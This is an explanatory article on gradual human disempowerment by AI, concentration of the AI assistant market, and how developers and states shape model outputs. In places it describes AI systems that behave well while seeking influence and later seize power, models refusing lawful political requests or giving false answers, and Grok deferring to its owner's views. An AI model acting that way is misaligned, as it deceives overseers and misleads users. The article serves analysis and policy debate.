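# Concentrated AI control over culture and the economy, and the gradual loss of human agency

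## What losing human agency without a takeover means

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over work and judgement that people used to supply. This could happen without any AI system seizing power and without any single failure that marks the turning point. A related concern is that a few companies or governments could gain enormous influence by controlling the AI systems that everybody else uses. The two concerns share many causes, but under concentrated control a small group of people would still hold power, while under gradual disempowerment nobody would.

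Both begin with ordinary uses of AI. The essay *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* quotes an example that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave on a New York Times podcast. When Clark was annoyed with a colleague, he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for questions that would help him see the conflict from the other side. He found this very useful before a hard conversation, and sometimes told the colleague what the exchange had suggested about their feelings. This is an example of AI mediation, in which an AI system stands between people and what they read, write, buy or decide.

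A trading firm can delegate decisions to software that chooses what to buy and sell and when, with no employee approving the individual orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper that named the hypothesis, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues list trading, product recommendation and logistics as areas where algorithms already make some of the choices. They think the total is still small compared with the decisions that individual people make.

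### Collective human agency

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value. Collective human agency is a whole population's capacity to decide together what it wants its economy, laws and culture to be like, bring some of it about, and change course if it dislikes the result.

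People can have this capacity without making every decision themselves. A town council that hires an engineer to design a bridge keeps its agency as long as it can reject the design or hire someone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegating to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Boudreaux worries that thousands or millions of acts of delegation, each perhaps reasonable on its own, could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

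A person can also lose agency in a single conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, uses the term situational disempowerment for cases where a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not their own, or acts against their own values. Deferring to an assistant does not count by itself. The study treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more structural, and suggests a link between the two. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams have absorbed judgements that are not theirs, important work could drift away from human values before AI systems do any of it on their own. This is a conjecture about competition, and conversations with assistants cannot confirm it.

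### Takeover, power concentration and gradual disempowerment

Arguments about "losing control" to AI often run together three different outcomes:

- **Takeover.** AI systems seize power suddenly, against the wishes of the people who built them.
- **Power concentration.** A few humans hold most power because they control the AI systems that do the work, guard the buildings and advise everyone else.
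- **Gradual disempowerment.** Influence drains away from all humans, including the executives and officials who ordered the automation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* describes a version of each: a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that annihilates humanity, a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world, and a slow erosion of human potential that no one directs.

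A remedy for one of these outcomes may not prevent the others. If developers learned to build aligned AI, meaning here AI that does what its developer or user intends, that would remove the main route to a takeover. Aligned AI would not stop power concentration, and might make it easier, since a small ruling group would need an obedient AI workforce. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because every AI system could follow its instructions while the combined result served nobody's interests.

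The outcomes can also follow one another. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which leaders adopt AI and benefit, so their competitors adopt it too. Some years later, a corporate board overrules its AI advisers and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they no longer understand their own services well enough to change them. In this scenario, a few humans first gain power and then lose it. The loss is the more contentious part, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that earlier debate mostly concerned power concentrating in a small group of humans.

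People can be disempowered without AI systems actively exercising power over them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by Bales that distinguishes domination, in which AI systems do exercise such power; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Bales was writing about takeover, but incapacitation and disenfranchisement could both happen without one.

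### The six-step argument

Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025 and restated it that July in *Position*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It has six steps:

1. People live within large societal systems, such as economies and states, which broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two kinds of influence keep these systems in line. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit influence comes from the fact that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
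3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems shape one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses elsewhere.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

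The first two steps describe the present, so they can be checked directly against evidence. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, without needing to care about the customer, and customers can pay for it mostly because they earn money from their own work.

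These figures show that the economy depends on people, but not that this dependence is what makes societal systems serve people, which the argument also requires. The best evidence for that stronger claim comes from rentier states, countries whose governments rely more on oil revenue and similar income than on taxes. These governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens, though oil states differ from others in more than their tax base. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it, so their view that it may matter more than elections is an inference.

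The third step of the argument is a prediction. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all cognitive work, leaving no comparable work to move to. If they are right, the weakening of people's economic influence follows almost automatically. A strike, for example, has little force against an employer who can run the business without the strikers. Votes are different, since the law does not make a ballot depend on the voter's usefulness. The conclusion that voting would weaken too requires the further premise that governments respect elections partly because they need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service.

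The fourth and fifth steps are partly observed and partly predicted. Companies have already used recommendation algorithms to make online content more addictive, and the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Nobody has yet observed the same process with far more capable AI and far less human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect remedies to go wrong under those conditions. For example, if a state taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

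In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The history of technology gives reason to expect conflict, mobilisation and reversals well before that point. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and propose countermeasures. But their account of how the economy, culture and states interact focuses on how remedies can backfire, and gives no way to judge how often they would succeed. The step from "losses can spread" to "losses will probably spread everywhere" is the least supported part of the argument.

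The final step is entirely a prediction, and it includes a separate claim that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. Evidence that people are delegating more, or even that they have lost much of their influence, would not show whether they could regain it. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but says the likelihood of such scenarios is very uncertain. It also lists the objection that advanced AI might help people avoid them.

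### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments or a state income as the share of output that pays for human labour falls towards zero. AI systems might produce most culture while human art flourishes at the margins. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but remain marginal within modern states. Elections would continue and public services might improve, but AI systems would draft the laws and carry them out.

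Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even in an economy that is rich by standard measures. Culture could become incomprehensible to them or actively harm them. A state that did not need its citizens might treat them as a nuisance to manage.

Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to notice and to evaluate. Growth and rising comfort would mask it. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a happy society. People who care only about welfare would have little reason to object to such a society, but those who think people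 should govern themselves would have strong reason to. The degree of loss is also separate from who ends up with the power, since power concentration could likewise leave most people comfortable but without influence, or destitute.

### History of the idea

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts threats to humanity's future by how they unfold. A "bang" is sudden extinction, while in a "whimper" a civilisation more advanced than ours arises, then develops gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only in traces. Bostrom had an evolutionary mechanism in mind, with selection favouring whatever spreads, and says little about institutions. Later versions of the argument kept the paper's idea that a process could be impossible to stop once it has started, even if it takes a very long time to play out.

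*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could gradually lose control of society through companies and governments. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured, but helps far less with goals that can't. An organisation can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Companies then optimise profit and police forces optimise reported crime, these measures stop reflecting what people cared about, and human reasoning has less and less effect on where society goes. A second part of the post describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, behave well while that helps them gain it, and later fail all at once. Both parts assume that developers have failed to make AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues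 drop that assumption, which is their main departure from Christiano.

The length of the slow phase is disputed. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that a partial loss of control would be unstable, because people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the phase might seem brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year before AI systems took over by force. If Shulman is right, gradual disempowerment is a short transition to either recovery or a takeover, and hardly deserves to count as a separate outcome.

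Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts an "accumulative" hypothesis with the usual "decisive" one. The accumulative hypothesis holds that many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a collapse, and in their milder scenario the economy keeps growing throughout. A society that absorbs shocks well would therefore be evidence against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis but not against theirs.

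By October 2026 the general press had picked up the idea. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains it through a fictional manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner reluctantly dismisses the staff after a competitor starts making cheaper hammers with robots and AI managers. The article discusses people losing skills and becoming mere "approvers" of what machines propose at greater length than the original paper does.

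### How developers train and deploy a language model

Many of the AI systems in these arguments are language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code and commands to other software. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent style or character.

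Post-training turns the model into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate, and people or other AI systems grade the answers it produces. Developers then adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely. Much of the model's tone, refusals and stated values comes from this stage. Some developers publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. Christiano's worry about measurable goals applies here too, because the adjustments follow the grades, and an answer can get a high grade without being what anyone wanted.

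Developers usually run their models on their own servers. People use the models through an app or through other companies' products, which add their own instructions before the user's message. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify. All copies of a version start from the same parameters, so a developer's choice in post-training carries over to everyone who uses that version.

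## Why a few AI systems serve so many people

OpenAI's ChatGPT, the most popular AI assistant, had about 1.2 billion weekly users by autumn 2026. Google counted a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, and Meta reported more than a billion for Meta AI in late 2025. Monthly totals include people who open an app only once a month, so they are higher than weekly totals for the same app would be. Adding the three figures would count many people more than once.

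### How concentrated the use is

Estimates of each assistant's share depend heavily on what is counted. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian news report on a study by the marketing agency Graphite, gives ChatGPT 81.4%, Claude 6.8% and Gemini 5% of website and mobile app sessions among six leading assistants from July to September. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) covers only website visits in September and gives ChatGPT 56.4%, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6%. Both sets of figures come from the data company Similarweb. Phone use probably explains most of the gap, since Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* reports that 89% of sessions are on mobile devices. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) uses active user counts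 from another firm, Sensor Tower, and gives ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that companies worldwide now spend $177 billion a year deploying AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of it, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Yue's (2026) summary of the report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. When companies pay to connect their own software directly to a language model, 55% of the money goes to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google.

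Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found OpenAI ahead with about 56% of model spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys covered different companies at different times, so both could be right, but neither ranking deserves much weight. Both found that the same three companies take most of the money. Payment records show a similar concentration. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and finds that 44.8% of Ramp's US customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI, followed by SpaceXAI with 6.3%.

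People also get AI answers without opening an assistant. Graphite's study found that Google's AI Overviews, generated summaries above the ordinary results, appear in 62% of US searches. OpenAI says ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. If both figures are roughly right, Google probably provides the AI answers Americans see most often when they look something up, even though ChatGPT leads among assistants.

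News is a much smaller use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter based on its international survey, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of those who don't. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, which gives an assistant influence over how people judge other outlets as well as what they read. The survey covers standalone chatbots, so the 10% excludes people who only see generated summaries while searching.

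### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's market share in percentage points and add up the results. Squaring gives large firms more weight. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, while a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

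Infobae's shares of website visits cover the most assistants:

| Assistant | Share of visits (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4 | 3,181.0 |
| Gemini | 25.0 | 625.0 |
| Claude | 9.6 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| Grok | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Copilot | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **HHI** | | **about 3,918** |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. ChatGPT alone contributes four-fifths of the index. The index is about 6,718 using Graphite's session data, which include mobile apps, slightly over 3,000 using Sensor Tower's active-user data, and about 4,070 using Menlo Ventures' figures for direct business access to models. The scores differ by up to about a factor of two depending on the data, but all are far above the threshold.

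The HHI leaves out much of what matters for influence. Microsoft's Copilot gets 1.5% of website visits, yet more than 90% of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey pay to use it in Microsoft's office software. Website visits also exclude AI Overviews and the models that run inside other companies' products. A visit to fix a spreadsheet formula counts as much as a visit to ask how to vote. The HHI also treats each firm as a separate competitor, although Google has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

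### Why use concentrates

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that is $100 per user for ten million users but $1 per user for a billion. A developer with a large audience can therefore charge less than a small rival, or spend the difference on the next model. Menlo Ventures puts spending on model development in 2026 at an annual rate of $102.5 billion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that money goes to serving existing customers, so a newcomer would not need to match all of it, but the cost of competing at the top has risen very fast.

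The specialised chips that train and run large models cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI reports that demand still exceeds supply. Even a well-funded late entrant therefore can't quickly match companies that ordered early or that design their own chips.

Default placement matters because many people use whatever is already on their device. *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, published by The Decoder, attributes Gemini's growth largely to Google's ability to send people there from Android phones and Google Search. Gemini also improved over that period, so the traffic figures can't show how much of the growth came from placement. In offices the effect works through purchasing, and 65% of companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey preferred established suppliers, citing trust, easier procurement and better integration with their existing systems.

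Many AI assistants save details from earlier conversations and use them to tailor later answers. This gives people a reason to stay with the same assistant, since switching may mean explaining their job, projects and preferences again. Businesses have a similar reason to stay when their staff have written instructions and tests around one model. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) found that only 11% of 150 surveyed technical leaders had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. They may have stayed because of the work they had already put in, or because they were satisfied with the product.

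### What spreads use out

The price of any given level of AI performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. For example, reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

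The estimate applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes, real users don't always switch, so they save less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Falling prices make older AI capabilities widely available. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. Hundreds of firms could supply buyers who were content with last year's performance, but most of the money still goes to the newest models. Kharazian finds that the top model lines from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of AI spending in October. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after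 a model first reaches a level of performance, and suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for that performance. A company that keeps reaching new levels first can keep charging a premium.

Switching between AI systems is also easier than switching between many other kinds of software. Anyone can open a rival assistant in a browser, and a programmer can often redirect a product's requests to another model by changing a few lines of code. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, which brought the HHI down from about 5,400 to 3,918. In The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, Kharazian describes an industry "where newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months". Menlo Ventures found a low rate of switching in 2025, but shares can also move when new customers choose differently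 or existing ones add a second supplier. The Andreessen Horowitz survey found that 81% of large companies use three or more families of models.

The leading AI developer can change without control spreading to more companies. Anthropic displaced OpenAI at the top of Menlo Ventures' rankings while the combined share of the three largest developers rose. Such competition keeps prices down and quality up, and it may well restrain a developer whose model annoys its customers. But a handful of companies still decide how the most widely used models behave.

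Open-weight models are a more direct challenge, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using and modifying it whatever the developer later does. The most popular ones in the US are Chinese. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of firms adopting Chinese models, which are cheap, capable and easy to customise.

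Menlo Ventures found that open-weight models' share of the text processed by AI in US businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year. Their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, because they cost about 13 cents per million tokens (the short fragments of text that models read and write), compared with 70 cents for closed models. Revenue therefore understates how much they are used. But businesses mostly use them alongside models from the large American developers. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8% of businesses that pay for AI used the platforms that commonly supply open-weight models, and 96.4% of those businesses also used OpenAI or Anthropic.

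US spending on open-weight models is also concentrated. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, accounts for 61% of it, and the HHI is about 4,100, close to that of the whole market. Moonshot has less continuing control over downloaded copies of Kimi than OpenAI has over ChatGPT, but every unmodified copy still reflects Moonshot's training choices.

### Monoculture

When many products rely on one model, they share its errors and its slant. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If five employers use five models whose mistakes are unrelated, about one good applicant in 100,000 gets five wrongful rejections. If all five use the same model in the same way, one in ten does. Each employer makes as many mistakes in both cases, but with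 a shared model all five reject the same people. Companies can give a shared model different instructions, which would make its errors overlap less than in this example.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each ranks the candidates using either its own human judgement or an algorithm available to both, and every ranking contains random errors. The firms choose in random order, each taking the remaining candidate it ranked highest. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they judge separately, the second firm may notice a strong candidate whom the first underrated.

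Now suppose one firm uses the algorithm, which is just accurate enough that the other firm would do equally well using it or relying on its own judgement. If the second firm relies on its own judgement, it does worse than before the algorithm existed, because the first firm now hires the best candidates more reliably. It would do no better by adopting the algorithm, so if both firms use it, both are worse off than when neither did. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, and together they will still hire worse people than before. The loss disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. The result also depends on firms competing for a limited pool of candidates, so it doesn't directly apply to a million people asking an assistant the same medical question, where the danger is that they could all get the same wrong answer.

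Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

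Some of this agreement may come from the tests. Even unrelated models would agree on a question with one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence of whether models share a slant when they write at length. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that buying from several companies gives independent opinions, and suggests the overlap could grow as models improve.

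Concentrated ownership and similar output are separate problems. Ten competing companies could sell models that all make the same mistakes, because they train on much the same text and aim for the same test scores, while one company could sell several models that make quite different mistakes. When a dominant company gives its model a slant, someone inside the company can reverse the decision, and customers can switch to a rival. Switching won't help if the competing models have converged on the same errors, and there may be no decision to reverse.

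## How developers and governments decide what a model says and values

A model's slant can come from a decision or from text that nobody chose for its politics. Developers can influence a model's answers at six points, and other people have some control over most of those points.

| Point of control | Who controls it | How fast it can change | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and indirectly whoever wrote the text | Months, usually with a new model | Very little, as most developers keep their data secret |
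| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who modifies an open-weight model | Days to weeks | Changed answers, if someone tested the old version, but not the cause |
| Model specification | The developer | Hours to rewrite, but the model changes only after more training | Changes to the text, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | The developer and companies that build products on the model | Minutes | Little, unless the company publishes the prompt or users extract it |
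| Retrieved sources | Whoever runs the search tool, and the authors of the pages | Minutes | Often the cited pages, but not why the tool picked them |
| Output filters | Whoever runs the service | Minutes to hours | That a reply was blocked, but not the rule behind it |

A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden, that a company adds before the user's message. System prompts, search tools and filters work only on the company's own service, but the effects of training remain in every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

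### Training data

Developers collect most of their training text from the web in bulk. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied how much of it comes from the Chinese state. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched any of about 730,000 articles the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

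Waight and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorised. They supplied the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly. They also gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on 6,400 state-scripted articles in Chinese. Its answers were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the same number of articles would probably affect a current commercial model less.

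Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintended. If they are right, a government that controls its own press already affects foreign models without regulating their developers, and the developers may not know it.

### Post-training and model specifications

The people and AI systems that grade answers in post-training need some standard for a good political answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that the choice of standard can't be neutral, because it affects which viewpoints a model expresses and whose values end up in public infrastructure. A published model specification at least lets outsiders see what the developer was aiming for.

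OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 both make political balance the default. OpenAI tells its models to describe significant viewpoints fairly and never to pursue an agenda of their own. It considers selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics to be ways of steering people. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides, and tells it to use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Neither company wants its models to treat every claim equally, so someone still has to decide which questions are open and which the evidence has settled.

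Both documents also oppose manipulation and support users' freedom to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic goes further on dependence, accepting reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on concentrated power. OpenAI promises not to let its models be used to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Anthropic asks Claude itself to refuse to help anyone, explicitly including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on protesters.

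Anthropic's rule would be the stronger protection if training reliably produced the behaviour, but Anthropic wrote the rule, controls the training, and can change both. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline models, and the company says it trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

### Grok's instructions and sources

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

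On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one user had only asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI didn't disclose what happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and The Decoder reports that the company then published its prompts.

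On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that a software update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The update had restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. The company had written those instructions itself, so it couldn't blame a rogue employee for them, as it had in February and May.

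A day later xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what its company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to reach its own conclusions.

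Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to follow its owner's views. This supports xAI's account, although Willison couldn't see whether post-training had encouraged the behavior. If the account is correct, Grok 4 followed its owner's views without anyone deciding that it should. Publishing the system prompt would not have warned users about this.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

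China regulates almost every point in the table. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must register services that could influence public opinion before launching them. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counts 611 services and 306 apps registered by November 2025.

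*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect that month, sets numerical requirements for these principles. Developers must reject any data source in which more than 5% of sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of sampled answers must avoid 31 listed risks, from subversion to trade secrets. The suggested tests include a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second set of questions covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by having its model avoid China altogether. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard. Its American translators say it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter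 parts.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the others between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A user who didn't already know who Liu was would have had no sign that the answer was false.

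In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% set in a foreign country and 29% set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

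The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (60% compared with 33%). This was true even when the request supported the government, with refusal rates of 54% for organising and 24% for opinions. The pattern resembles Chinese social media censorship, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism. But the models still refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Most of them could tell the two kinds of request apart when asked to classify them.

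Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals. Chinese models also learn from censored text, and their developers may serve different markets. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and other models on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general difference in quality or caution. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, but that is a single case. Liu and colleagues found that American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in another country. Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain this, so some of the effect may come from general caution about politically risky requests.

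Outsiders can count deleted social media posts, but usually only the user sees a model's refusal. Counting refusals also misses evasive answers, which made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish restrictions in the models' parameters from filters on the companies' servers. But they found a smaller gap between requests about China and requests about other countries in two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which suggests that some restrictions may remain in downloaded copies.

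### The US government as a buyer

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The models should be truthful, and their developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget director, requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies must ask for basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for system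 prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and details of any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

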